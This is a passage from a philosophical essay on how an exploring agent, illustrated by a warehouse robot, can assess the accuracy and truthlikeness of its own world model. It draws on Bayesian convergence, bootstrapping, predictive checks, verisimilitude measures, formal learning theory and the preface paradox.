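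Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that these theorems depend on *countable additivity*. Under this rule, if at most one of an endless list of possibilities can be true, the probability that one of them is true must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. An agent that considers every whole number equally likely to be the answer to some question breaks the rule, because it has to give each number a probability of zero, and the zeros don't add up to 1. Some Bayesians require this only for finite lists. They can doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth, so Belot's argument does not apply to them.

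But an agent can have such doubts and still act as if it had none. In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) discuss Elga's example of an agent that is certain in advance that it will end up certain of the wrong answer. Once it does, it can't tell its false certainty from a true one, and it makes the same decisions as an agent that never had any doubts. Gong and colleagues therefore deny that such an agent is modest in the ordinary sense.

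Giving up countable additivity doesn't help the robot either, because the limit of four in a billion applies to 1,000 forecasts and so requires only finite additivity.

Belot's argument establishes that a Bayesian agent's certainty of success comes from its initial probabilities, so the agent would be just as certain if those probabilities were badly chosen. It doesn't establish that the robot will probably fail, because records can be typical in his sense without being probable, and nobody in the warehouse is moving doors to confuse the robot. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022) goes further and argues that Belot's topological conditions are self-defeating, because they require extreme initial opinions about matters such as long-run frequencies.

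### An instrument that checks itself

The same problem arises for agents that don't use Bayes' rule. In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne who has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. Titelbaum discusses the case in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Each day Roxanne reads the gauge and forms a belief about how much fuel is in the tank. She compares the belief with the reading, finds that they match, and counts this as a success for the gauge. After many days without a mismatch, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. The gauge is in fact reliable, but her comparisons gave her no reason to think so, because she never looked in the tank.

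A robot makes Roxanne's mistake if it checks its map with a sensor that it calibrated using the map. Suppose its map gives the length of the main aisle as 40 metres. The robot drives down the aisle, counts 400 turns of its wheels, and concludes that each turn covers 10 centimetres. To check the map, it drives down the aisle again, counts 400 turns, multiplies by 10 centimetres, gets 40 metres, and records that the map is right. The robot would still get 40 metres if the aisle were 42 metres long. Because the result is certain whether the map is right or wrong, by Bayes' rule it is no evidence that the map is right.

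The robot can learn more by measuring other aisles. It assumes that each turn of its wheels covers 10 centimetres, but each turn covers 10.5. An aisle that the map correctly gives as 21 metres therefore takes 200 turns, which the robot converts to 20 metres. The mismatch shows that something is wrong. But if every length on the map is too short by that same proportion, all the measurements will match the map and the robot won't detect the error.

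Philosophers disagree about whether reasoning like Roxanne's can justify a belief. *Reliabilists* hold that justification depends on how the agent arrived at the belief. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* gives a basic version in which a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process and the agent has no reasons to give it up (*defeaters*). Roxanne's gauge is reliable, so on this view she is justified in believing that the tank is full, even though she has never checked the gauge. She can also see that the gauge reads "full". It seems to follow that she is justified in believing that the gauge is right and, after enough days, that it is reliable. Vogel and Stewart Cohen independently used this result as an objection to reliabilism. In *Bootstrap and rollback*, Kallestrup (2012) finds recent attempts to accept the result inadequate.

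A reliabilist could reply that Roxanne's procedure as a whole is unreliable, because it would give any gauge a perfect score. The warehouse robot would have the same problem if it checked its table against its log. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* proposes the more general solution of keeping reliabilism but also requiring an agent's methods to cohere with each other.

*Internalists* hold that justification depends on reasons available to the agent itself. The philosopher Barnett argues that it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability. By this standard, Roxanne isn't even justified in believing that the tank is full. A robot following this rule would have to distrust every reading until it had some reason to trust its sensors, and it may have no way to get such a reason without using them.

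Two robots could have identical logs even if one had a good sensor and the other had a bad sensor that happened to produce the same readings. According to reliabilists, only the first robot is justified in believing its readings. An examiner who can test the sensors can apply this standard, but neither robot can tell which of the two it is. Reliabilism may be right about what justification is, but a robot estimating its own accuracy needs reasons that it can find in its log. The internalist standard, which counts only reasons available to the robot, is more useful for this purpose. By that standard, neither robot has learned anything about its sensor by comparing the sensor's readings with themselves.

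### Checks that can reject every hypothesis

The robot with two wrong hypotheses can discover its mistake by comparing each hypothesis with the results it observed instead of with the other hypothesis. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi recommend checks of this kind in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010). One such check is the *posterior predictive check*, in which an agent simulates data from its fitted model and looks for differences from the real data.

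If the robot simulates 1,000 tests with an error rate of 10 percent, it will usually get between 80 and 120 failures. The real tests produced 50. The chance of 50 or fewer is less than one in 100 million, so even a million such simulations would probably not include a result that low. The 1 percent hypothesis fits the result even less well, because it predicts about 10 failures. The robot can therefore reject both hypotheses, although it had given one of them nearly all the probability.

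Gelman and Shalizi object to the idea that scientists learn by updating the probabilities that competing models are true. They prefer to build a model, use it as long as it works, and look for where it fails. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) traces this approach partly to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should subject their claims to repeated criticism and strong tests.

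A predictive check can find only the kinds of mismatch that the agent looks for. Suppose the door is open on even days and locked on odd ones, but the robot believes it is open with some fixed probability each day. After 100 days the robot will estimate this probability at one half. If it compares the number of open days in its simulations with the number in its log, it will find nothing wrong. But if it counts how often the door was in the same state two days running, it will find about 50 cases in each simulation and none in the log. Dawid makes the same point about calibration, noting that a forecaster may be calibrated over all days together but not over the days that follow a success.

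The robot also has to decide what to test before it looks at the results, because any long log contains some strange features by chance. If it checks 100 independent features of a correct model, and each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. If it lists the 100 features in advance and lowers the threshold for each to 0.05 percent, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5 percent. Dawid's theorem similarly requires the examiner to decide whether to include each forecast before seeing its outcome. Otherwise, the examiner could pick only the days when the event didn't happen and make even a good forecaster look bad.

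Suppose the robot adds a 5 percent error rate to its hypotheses because 50 of its 1,000 tests failed. The revised hypotheses are bound to fit those tests, so the robot needs new tests to check them. Before taking new readings, it should record where it will test, what it predicts and what would count as a failure, so that it can't reinterpret an unexpected reading to suit the prediction. This doesn't help with places the robot can't reach, or with a sensor that gives the predicted reading when something else has happened.

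### Other sensors and other explorers

The robot needs another source of information to find out whether its sensor is wrong. For example, Roxanne could put a stick in the tank. With three sensors, the robot can work out how often each one is wrong without learning the truth, if their errors are independent.

Suppose each sensor answers yes or no. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be their error rates, and let d₁₂ be how often the first two disagree. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

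d₁₂ = a₁(1 − a₂) + a₂(1 − a₁)

which is the same as

1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2a₁)(1 − 2a₂)

The other two pairs have equations of the same form. Multiplying the two that contain a₁ and dividing by the third gives

(1 − 2a₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃)

The robot can count all the disagreements on the right-hand side. If they are 26, 23 and 14 percent, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.54/0.72, or 0.36. Then 1 − 2a₁ is 0.6 and the first sensor is wrong 20 percent of the time. (The robot also has to assume that its sensors are right more often than not, since −0.6 solves the equation too.)

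Now suppose that in 10 percent of cases, glare from the floor reverses all three answers. The sensors disagree as often as before, so the robot still calculates an error rate of 20 percent for the first sensor, but the true rate is now 26 percent. The robot can't detect errors that all its sensors share, and three cameras in the same glare are likely to share many. A camera, a wheel counter and a bumper would be better because they work in different ways, so fewer things would mislead all three.

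A second robot can supply a hypothesis that the first one lacks. Suppose a robot from another manufacturer considers only two error rates, 2 and 6 percent. After looking at the first robot's 1,000 tests, it becomes nearly certain of 6 percent. The two robots now disagree, although they have the same data. If they pool their hypotheses, they can compare 6 percent with the first robot's 10 percent. The 50 failures are about seven million times more probable at 6 percent, so the first robot will switch to that rate, which is closer to the truth.

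*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* proposes that Bayesian modesty should mean something like a willingness among rivals to let new facts settle their disputes. A robot could meet this standard in practice, unlike a standard of certainty about the infinite future. But rivals can agree on something false. Two robots from the first factory would both start with 1 and 10 percent, and if each ran 1,000 tests and shared the results, they would agree on 10 percent even more confidently than before.

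## What "true", "false" and "neither" mean when said of a model

Once the examiner has counted 6,650 right entries and 350 wrong ones, he has nothing more to find out about the robot's table, but he may still not know what to call it. "True" is plainly wrong, but "false" seems harsh for a table with 95 percent of its entries right. Some philosophers would reject both words because they don't think a model can be true or false.

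### Can a model be true at all?

A map is a sheet of paper with marks on it, and a sheet of paper is neither true nor false. In *Mirrors without warnings*, Frigg and Nguyen (2019) say that such an object becomes a representation when someone takes it to stand for a particular thing and there is a *key*, a rule that converts features of the model into claims about that thing. In their example, Chicago and London are about 40 centimetres apart on a world map. The key is the map's scale, 1 millimetre to 10 miles, which converts that distance into the claim that the cities are about 4,000 miles apart.

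The philosopher Ronald Giere also separated the model from claims about it. He took a model to be an abstract object, such as an ideal pendulum, and applied "true" and "false" to the hypothesis that a real pendulum resembles it in certain respects and to a certain degree. According to Frigg and Nguyen, much of the literature agrees that models are not linguistic and so are not strictly true or false. Uskali Mäki holds that models can be true even if they are not linguistic, while Adam Toon and Arnon Levy understand models as linguistic.

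The dispute matters most for models that look false but work well. The Hardy–Weinberg model, which is standard in genetics, describes an infinite population that mates at random, but no real population is infinite. The philosopher Catherine Elgin concludes that science can accept some falsehoods because they help us understand things. Frigg and Nguyen reply that the model is false only if we read it literally. With the right key, the infinite population translates into the claim that a real population is large enough for chance effects to be negligible, which may well be true.

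If we choose the key after seeing the results, we can also make a bad model look accurate. Suppose the robot's map gives every length about 5 percent too short. A key that multiplies lengths by 1.05 makes the map accurate. A more contrived key could make the robot's table perfect by replacing each of its 350 wrong entries with the right one. So we have to choose the key before the test. Frigg and Nguyen acknowledge that scientists rarely write their keys down and that students learn them on the job, which makes it harder to tell whether anyone has changed the key after the test.

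The warehouse robot's planning program fixes the key in advance by treating each entry as a prediction that a certain state will follow a certain action, so the table amounts to 7,000 claims. Romero (2026) judges models this way in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*. He holds that truth belongs to propositions, and that we can assess a model only through a finite set of testable claims that follow from it. Giere and Mäki would disagree about whether the table itself can be true, but with this key they would both count 6,650 correct predictions.

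If the model as a whole is the claim that all 7,000 predictions are right, a single error makes it false. This standard is too strict to be much use for large models, because it makes almost all of them false, whether they have one wrong entry or thousands. Even if each entry were right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance that all 7,000 were right would be 0.999⁷⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

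### Four meanings of "neither"

People who call a model neither true nor false may mean that it contains no claims at all. The robot's memory contains a long string of ones and zeros, which can't be checked without a rule for reading them. People may also mean that the model contains claims, but none about the matter in question. The robot's table has blank entries for 3,000 situations, so it contains no predictions about them.

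Others mean that the model is right in some parts and wrong in others. Strictly speaking, the robot's table is then false, but calling it false leaves out the 6,650 correct entries. Still others may mean that the evidence doesn't show whether the model is true or false. An entry based on a single reading is already either right or wrong, but only the examiner can tell which.

| Case | Why someone might say "neither" | What would change this |
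|---|---|---|
| The ones and zeros in the robot's memory, with no rule for reading them | They make no claim | A key |
| A blank entry | The model makes no prediction here | A prediction |
| The table of 7,000 entries | 6,650 are right and 350 are wrong | Judging each entry separately |
| An entry based on one reading | The robot can't tell whether it is right | More readings |
| The claim that a crate was full, after the robot has destroyed its contents | The robot can't tell whether it is right | Possibly nothing |

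A situation's row can depend on how the designers build the model. For example, if the robot fills a blank with a guess, its table makes a prediction about that situation, but the robot can't tell whether the prediction is right.

A claim can be true or false even when the robot lacks the evidence to tell which. If the robot can't tell whether a door is locked, that doesn't make the door neither locked nor unlocked. The uncertainty comes from what the robot has logged so far, and it can disappear without any change to the door or the table.

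### Partial structures and quasi-truth

Logicians use *partial structures* to represent an incomplete picture without treating the gaps as false. In an ordinary logical structure, a relation either holds between two things or doesn't, but a partial structure can also leave the case open. Irene Mikenberg, Newton da Costa and Rolando Chuaqui introduced partial structures in 1986, and da Costa and Steven French later applied them to scientific theories.

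For example, suppose the warehouse has three rooms, A, B and C, and the relation is "a passage joins these two rooms". The robot has driven from A to B, so the relation holds for that pair. It has followed the whole wall between A and C without finding an opening, so the relation doesn't hold for that pair. It hasn't looked at the wall between B and C, so that case is undetermined. There are two ways to complete the model, one with a passage between B and C and one without.

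A sentence is *quasi-true* if it is true in at least one admissible completion. "The robot can drive from A to C" is quasi-true because it is true in the completion that has a passage between B and C, where the robot can go through B. "The robot can't drive from A to C" is true in the other completion, so it is also quasi-true. The two sentences contradict each other, so one of them is false despite being quasi-true. Their conjunction is not quasi-true, because they are not both true in any completion.

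The robot can use other things it accepts to decide which completions are admissible. Suppose it accepts that fire regulations require a passage from every room to at least one of the others. C has no passage to A, so it must have one to B. Only one admissible completion is left, and "The robot can't drive from A to C" is no longer quasi-true.

If everything the robot has recorded and accepted is right, the actual layout is one of the admissible completions, so every true sentence is also quasi-true. Quasi-truth is then strictly weaker than truth. But if the robot misread its sensor and recorded a passage between A and B that doesn't exist, the sentence "No passage joins A and B" is true but not quasi-true, because every admissible completion includes the mistaken passage.

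This limits what quasi-truth can show about the robot's model. The robot copied all 7,000 entries from its log, so the whole table, including the 350 errors, is quasi-true relative to that log. An examiner who built a partial structure from the real results in the same 7,000 situations would find that the table is not quasi-true. Quasi-truth also differs from truth as William James meant it, since a sentence can be quasi-true without being useful.

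Quasi-truth also doesn't come in degrees. Judged against the examiner's structure, a table with one error isn't quasi-true, and neither is a table with 7,000 errors. Romero points out that the framework suits incomplete information but generally doesn't measure how well the parts of a description agree with the evidence.

### Popper's attempt to rank false theories

Truthlikeness, also called verisimilitude, is closeness to the whole truth about some subject. Karl Popper needed a measure of it because he believed both that science aims at truth and that most of its theories turn out to be false. Science can then make progress only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. Someone who thinks there are nine is wrong, but much less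 wrong than someone who thinks there are nine billion.

Popper's definition of closeness to the truth, from the early 1960s, compares theories by their logical consequences. One theory is closer to the truth than another if it has all the other's true consequences and more, without any additional false ones. It is also closer if it has fewer false consequences without losing any true ones.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory. Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*, give the proof in two steps, one for each way a theory might be closer to the truth.

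Suppose A and B are both false, and A has a true consequence *a* that B lacks. Since A is false, it also has some false consequence *f*. The sentence "*a* and *f*" is false and follows from A. It doesn't follow from B, because then *a* would follow from B too. So A also has a false consequence that B lacks.

Now suppose that B has a false consequence *g* that A lacks, and let *f* again be a false consequence of A. The sentence "if *f* then *g*" is true, because in logic it counts as true whenever *f* is false. It follows from B, because *g* does. It doesn't follow from A, because A implies *f* and would then imply *g* too. So B also has a true consequence that A lacks.

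Suppose one robot in the warehouse wrongly believes that a ramp is passable and has no other beliefs. Another robot believes this too, but also correctly believes that a door is open. By Popper's definition, neither robot is closer to the truth than the other, even though the second seems to know more. This is because the second robot's beliefs also imply that the door is open and the ramp is passable, a false statement that doesn't follow from the first robot's belief.

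If we measured a theory's closeness to the truth by counting only its true consequences, as Popper was tempted to do, adding any claim to a false theory would bring it closer to the truth, however absurd the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". By this measure, the warehouse robot could always improve its model by filling the blanks with random guesses.

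### Counting hits and misses

A more successful approach is to count only a theory's basic claims instead of everything that follows from them. Cevolani, Crupi and Festa (2011), in *Verisimilitude and Belief Change for Conjunctive Theories*, consider theories that answer some of *n* independent yes-or-no questions and leave the rest open. Their *contrast measure* rewards true answers and penalises false ones:

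truthlikeness = (true claims)/n − k × (false claims)/n

The weight *k* is greater than zero and determines how much each false claim lowers the score. If *k* = 1, one false claim cancels out one true claim. A blank does not lower the score. The measure avoids Tichý and Miller's result because it counts only basic claims, and "the door is open and the ramp is passable" is not a basic claim.

We can apply the measure to the robot's table by treating each entry as one claim. The table then scores

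(6,650 − 350k) / 10,000

With *k* = 1 the score is 0.63. With *k* = 19 it is zero, the same as for an empty table, and with any higher *k* the robot would score better with an empty table. With *k* = 0 it would be 0.665, the overall accuracy F when blanks score nothing. But Cevolani and colleagues require *k* to be positive, so a wrong entry always lowers the score more than a blank one.

The formula leaves *k* to be chosen. A robot that only wastes a minute when it finds a door locked can use a low value, while one that might fall off a loading dock needs a high one. This choice can change how two models rank, but a model with all the other's correct claims and no additional errors scores at least as well whatever *k* is.

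A true model can score much lower than a false one. If the robot deleted everything except one correct entry, its model would be true but would score only 0.0001. *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox* (Cevolani, 2017) makes a similar comparison from physics. Newton's theory is strictly speaking false, but it seems much closer to the whole truth than the bare statement that planets orbit the sun.

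The measure gives no credit for information that doesn't answer any basic question by itself. Suppose door 1 is locked and door 2 is open, and a robot knows only that at least one of them is locked. This is true and could be useful, but it scores zero because it contains no basic claim.

One alternative is to average the distances from the truth over all the possibilities a statement allows, where distance is the number of doors in the wrong state. "At least one is locked" allows three possibilities, with distances of 0, 1 and 2, so the average is 1. For a robot that knows nothing about the doors, all four possibilities remain open, with distances of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the average is also 1. Under this measure too, the robot gets no credit for its knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares several such measures, each with some results that seem wrong, and none has won general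 acceptance.

### How the choice of language changes the count

Miller raised the more basic objection that the number of errors in a theory depends on the language in which we state it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with invented words for the weather, but an example with three doors works equally well.

Suppose all three doors are open. Robot X believes that door 1 is locked and the others are open, so it makes one error. Robot Y believes that all three are locked, so it makes three. Now we instead record the state of door 1, and then whether each of the other doors is in the same state as door 1. The two formats contain the same information. But X now makes three errors, since it is wrong about door 1 and wrongly believes that the other two doors differ from it. Y makes only one, about door 1, because it correctly believes that the other two match it.

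| Belief | Errors when we record each door | Errors when we compare doors 2 and 3 with door 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X: door 1 locked, doors 2 and 3 open | 1 | 3 |
| Y: all three locked | 3 | 1 |

One reply is that some properties are more fundamental than others, so that "open" is a real feature of a door and "in the same state as door 1" isn't. Another is that the two formats don't express the same propositions, because they differ on which possibilities are close to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the second reply is unsatisfying by itself, because two groups of researchers could respond to the same circumstances in different languages, and one would end up close to the truth while the other was far from it.

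In the warehouse, the first format is more practical because the robot tests a door by trying to go through it, so each entry corresponds to the result of one action. This is enough to decide which format to use when counting the entries in a table of situations, although the scores, like F, still depend on how finely the designers divide the building.

### Expected truthlikeness

The robot could calculate its model's truthlikeness only if it knew which entries were wrong. Some critics conclude that the concept is useless, because we can't tell how close we are to the truth unless we can find out what the truth is, and then we don't need truthlikeness.

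Ilkka Niiniluoto's answer, which he first explored in 1977, was to estimate truthlikeness in the way we estimate other things we can't observe. List the complete descriptions C₁, C₂, … that might be true. For each one, calculate how truthlike the model A would be if that description were true, and weight the result by the probability of the description given the evidence *e*:

expected truthlikeness of A = Σ TL(A | Cᵢ) × P(Cᵢ | e)

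Expected truthlikeness is different from the probability that A is true. We know there are eight planets, so the claim that there are seven has probability zero. But its expected truthlikeness is high, because seven is as close as a wrong answer can get. "Either there are eight planets or there aren't" is certain to be true, but its expected truthlikeness is low because it gives no information about how many planets there are.

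The probabilities in the formula depend partly on what the agent believed before it had any evidence. Suppose the robot knows from fresh tests that about 350 of its entries are wrong, but a door it has never opened may lead to another 10,000 situations. With k = 1, its table scores 0.63 if nothing is behind the door and 0.315 if the extra situations exist. If the robot considers the two equally probable, the expected truthlikeness is 0.47. If it is 90 percent sure that nothing is there, it is 0.60. As with the ramp, taking more steps on the near side of the door doesn't change these probabilities.

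The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* describes a simple setting in which the estimate does approach the actual value. Each complete hypothesis states which kinds of things exist, and all the hypotheses start out equally probable, as the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed. If the agent keeps observing and finds no new kinds, it becomes almost certain that it has seen every kind. Its estimate is correct if every kind that exists eventually turns up. If one kind exists only behind the closed door, the agent becomes almost certain of something false, and its estimate approaches the wrong value.

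The choice of initial probabilities can also prevent learning. Under an earlier proposal by Rudolf Carnap, every universal law about an infinite universe starts with probability zero. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, whatever the evidence, so an agent that started this way could never come to believe such a law.

Reliable new information can make a false theory less truthlike. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone believes that there are either 7 planets or 100. They then learn, correctly, that there are more than 7, and validly conclude that there are 100, which takes them further from the truth. This can happen when an agent combines a true observation with a false belief. An agent that only fills blanks with correct answers avoids this under the contrast measure, because each correct answer raises the score.

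### Deciding which entries to keep

The robot can use expected truthlikeness to compare versions of its table without knowing how large the warehouse is. By the contrast measure, an entry that is right with probability *p* adds p − k(1 − p) to the expected number of hits minus weighted misses. This is positive when

p > k / (1 + k)

so the robot should keep the entries above this threshold and delete the rest. The number of situations in the domain affects all the scores in the same proportion, so it can't change which version scores highest.

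With k = 1 the threshold is 0.5. Fresh tests indicate that the entries for situations the robot has met once are right with probability 0.80 and the others with probability 0.975, so it should keep both groups. With k = 10 the threshold is about 0.91, so the robot should delete the 1,000 entries for situations it has met once. This would remove 800 right entries and 200 wrong ones, and raise its score from 0.315 to 0.435.

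Cevolani proves that, for theories made up of basic claims, we maximise expected truthlikeness by accepting each claim whose probability is above a certain threshold. He uses this result to address the *preface paradox*, which David Makinson described in 1965. An author believes every statement in a book, but apologises in the preface for the errors the book must contain. The robot is in the same position. Each of its 6,000 better-tested entries is 97.5 percent likely to be right, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all 6,000 are right is about one in 10⁶⁶.

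Cevolani thinks the author can rationally accept the whole book as the best available approximation to the truth while being almost certain that it is false. Many people would say that nobody can *believe* something they are sure is false, though they can accept it for some purpose, as an engineer accepts Newtonian mechanics when designing a bridge. Cevolani considers this distinction between believing and accepting irrelevant here. The robot can plan without settling the question, because it can use an entry while giving it a probability below 1.

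### Reporting accuracy and coverage separately

The scores so far treat a slightly wrong prediction like a completely wrong one. Romero gives partial credit for near misses. He divides the difference between the predicted and measured values by a suitable scale and subtracts the result from 1. If the robot's map gives an aisle as 40 metres and a reliable measurement gives 42, the entry scores 1 − 2/42, or about 0.95, using the measured length as the scale. An entry scores zero if the difference is at least as large as the scale. The score for a whole model is the average over its claims, weighted by how relevant each one is to the problem.

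The weights stop irrelevant successes from hiding an important failure. In one of his examples, a laboratory report predicts an electrical resistance of 10 ohms when the measured value is 100, so the prediction scores 0.1. The report also contains nine perfectly accurate measurements of marks on the specimen holder, which raise the unweighted average to 0.91. If the marks are irrelevant to the resistance, they get a weight of zero and the score returns to 0.1.

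Even with suitable weights, a high average can hide an important error. A robot that is right about 95 percent of its entries may be wrong about the edge of the loading dock. Romero therefore says we have to check indispensable requirements separately.

His scores also depend on the choice of scale. He compares two descriptions of a pair of resistors measured at 100 and 200 ohms. The first gives 90 and 240 ohms, and the second gives 98 and 250. If we divide each error by the measured value, the second description scores higher (0.865 against 0.85). If we divide both errors by a common operating range of 200 ohms, the first scores higher (0.875 against 0.87).

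A faulty instrument can reverse a ranking too. Suppose the true value is 100, but a biased instrument reads 110. On a scale of 100, a prediction of 110 then scores 1 and a correct prediction of 100 scores 0.9. Romero accepts such scores as estimates of truth only if there is independent reason to trust the measurement.

Romero differs most from the other approaches in giving no score, rather than a zero, to claims that nobody can assess. He recommends reporting what the assessment covered alongside the average. The table below compares the robot's model with two others as an examiner would score them. One has the robot's correct entries plus a wrong guess for each of the 3,000 unseen situations. The other has only 2,000 entries, all correct.

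| Model | Strictly true? | F | Contrast measure (k = 1) | Average accuracy of its predictions | Share of situations with a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's table | No | 0.665 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 70% |
| The same table with 3,000 wrong guesses added | No | 0.665 | 0.33 | 0.665 | 100% |
| 2,000 correct entries | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 20% |

F is the same for the first two models. The contrast measure separates them, but a score of 0.20 could come from a short table with no errors or from a full table with 60 percent of its entries right. The last two columns distinguish all these cases.

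## Which of these verdicts exploration can justify

Unlike the examiner, the robot has only its log and its tests, and some claims about the model need far more evidence than others. One failed prediction proves that the model is wrong somewhere, provided that the robot read the result correctly. Proving that the model is right everywhere would take a full check, and even thousands of successful predictions would not be enough without one.

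### Verifiable, refutable and decidable

*The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) calls a hypothesis *verifiable* if some method never draws a false conclusion and, if the hypothesis is true, eventually concludes that it is. A hypothesis is *refutable* if its negation is verifiable, and *decidable* if it is both verifiable and refutable. For example, someone watching an unknown computer program can verify that it will stop, by waiting until it does, but can't verify that it will run forever.

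Therefore, if the domain is deterministic and the readings are reliable, "wrong somewhere" is verifiable and "right everywhere" is refutable. Both become decidable if the robot can also check every situation and knows when it has finished. In a warehouse known to have 10,000 situations, all of which the robot can reach, checking them all takes 10,000 tests.

There is also a weaker standard. Genin and Kelly (2018), in *Inductive vs. Deductive Statistical Inference*, call a hypothesis *decidable in the limit* if some method eventually settles on the right answer, whether the hypothesis is true or false, though it may give wrong answers first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates this with the question of whether all ravens are black. A bold ornithologist answers yes after seeing one black raven, and changes that answer only on finding a raven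 of another colour. A sceptical one waits for proof, and so never answers if all ravens are black. In that case the bold ornithologist is right from the first bird onwards, but can never be certain of it.

Until a prediction fails, a bold robot claims that its model is right everywhere. This method settles on the right answer only if the robot eventually tests every situation. If the only errors are behind a door it never opens, it will never withdraw its false claim. The encyclopedia points out that such a generalization at least fits everything the inquirer observes, but that won't help a robot whose owners later send it through the door.

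Some claims are decidable in the limit even though no single observation could refute them. Suppose a door is either open on all but finitely many days or locked on all but finitely many. A record of 100 open days and 50 locked ones fits both hypotheses, because either group could be the exceptions. For a similar problem about swans, the encyclopedia keeps the current hypothesis until more than 70 percent of the observations support the other one. If one of the hypotheses is true, its exceptions eventually run out and the robot settles on it. If the door is open on even days and locked on odd ones, both hypotheses are false, but the robot still settles on one of them.

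Belot's question, whether a door's record will ever settle into a repeating pattern, is harder. A robot could list every possible pattern and always choose the first one that fits the record so far. It will eventually settle on the right pattern if there is one, but otherwise it will keep moving down the list and never settle on "no pattern". Genin and Kelly call such a hypothesis *verifiable in the limit*.

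The robot can also decline to give a verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Formal Learning Theory* lets a method answer "?" while it waits for more evidence, and doesn't count a later move from "?" to a definite answer as a change of mind.

### Claims about error rates

A random sample can't strictly prove anything about an error rate. Even a table with only 950 correct entries out of 7,000 could pass 950 of 1,000 random tests, though the chance is tiny. Genin and Kelly therefore allow a method some chance α of wrongly concluding that a hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is true, the method's chance of concluding so must approach 1 as the sample grows. They call a hypothesis statistically verifiable if such a method exists for every α above zero.

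They prove that, under mild conditions, the statistically verifiable hypotheses are the *open* ones. Roughly, an open hypothesis is one that, if true, would still be true if all the probabilities were very slightly different. "More than 60 percent of my entries are right" is open, because if the true share is 61 percent, the claim would also hold at 60.9. "This coin lands heads exactly half the time" is not open, because the slightest bias makes it false. It is refutable but not verifiable. ("At least 60 percent" isn't open in general either. With 10,000 equally weighted situations, though, it means the same as "more than 59.99 percent", so the difference doesn't matter in the warehouse.)

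Their proof includes a test that the robot could use. After n random tests, it concludes that more than a share b of its entries are right if the share of successes is at least

b + √(ln(π²n²/(6α)) / (2n))

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of a false conclusion at the n-th test is at most 6α/(π²n²). The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so the chance of ever drawing a false conclusion is at most α. The robot can therefore check its results after every test and stop at any point, but this requires a wider margin. With α = 0.05, the margin after 1,000 tests is 9.3 percentage points, compared with 3.9 if the robot had planned to check only once, at the end.

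A false claim about an exact value can easily pass a test. Genin (2022), in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*, notes that a standard test rarely rejects a true hypothesis of this kind but is likely to accept one that is only slightly false. For example, suppose the robot tests 1,000 entries to see whether its error rate is exactly 5 percent, and the true rate is 5.1 percent. A standard test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm will accept the wrong figure about 95 percent of the time.

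This matters for models of domains that involve chance, because those models contain many exact values. An agent can't verify that a gate jams with probability exactly 0.3, but if that is the true value, it can verify that the probability is between 0.29 and 0.31 by pushing the gate enough times.

### Believing every entry but not the whole table

If a model makes 10,000 independent predictions, each 99.9 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 0.00005. For that chance to reach 95 percent, each prediction could have at most about a one in 195,000 chance of being wrong.

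The result is different if the predictions depend on each other. If they all follow from a single law that is 99.9 percent likely to be true, the chance that they are all right is at least 99.9 percent.

An agent can therefore have good reason to believe each of its predictions and also to believe that some of them are wrong. This is the preface paradox again. Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) describes a writer who expects errors in his new book because readers found some in his earlier ones.

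Similarly, once the robot has corrected the 50 entries that failed its tests, it no longer knows of any wrong entry, but it has excellent evidence that some remain. If those 50 had been the only errors among the 7,000 entries, the chance of a random draw of 1,000 including all of them would have been less than (1/7)⁵⁰, or about one in 10⁴².

Makinson tentatively answered that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set as a whole isn't. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that the author must change his beliefs to have a rational set. *The preface paradox dissolved* (1987) describes the puzzle as a duty to give up a belief that one has a right to keep. The robot doesn't know which entry to give up, since any entry it picks is probably right.

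The paradox relies on the *conjunction rule*, which says that anyone who believes A and B separately should also believe "A and B". A robot that follows this rule must either believe that its whole table is right, against the evidence, or stop believing most of the entries. Suppose it believes a set of entries only if they are at least 95 percent likely to all be right. If each entry is right with probability 0.975, independently of the others, the robot can believe two of them (0.975² = 0.951) but not three (0.975³ = 0.927).

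A robot that gives up the conjunction rule can believe each entry and still deny that the whole table is right. But planning requires it to combine entries. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, concludes that the rule is unreliable in uncertain reasoning, but partly restores it as a "lossy" rule. He also accepts that inconsistent beliefs can sometimes be rational. The robot can keep track of the loss by adding up the chances of error. If a route depends on four entries and each has a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10 percent, whether or not the errors are independent. This approach seems better for an exploring agent, because it can use almost all of what it has learned and still reject plans that depend on too many uncertain entries.

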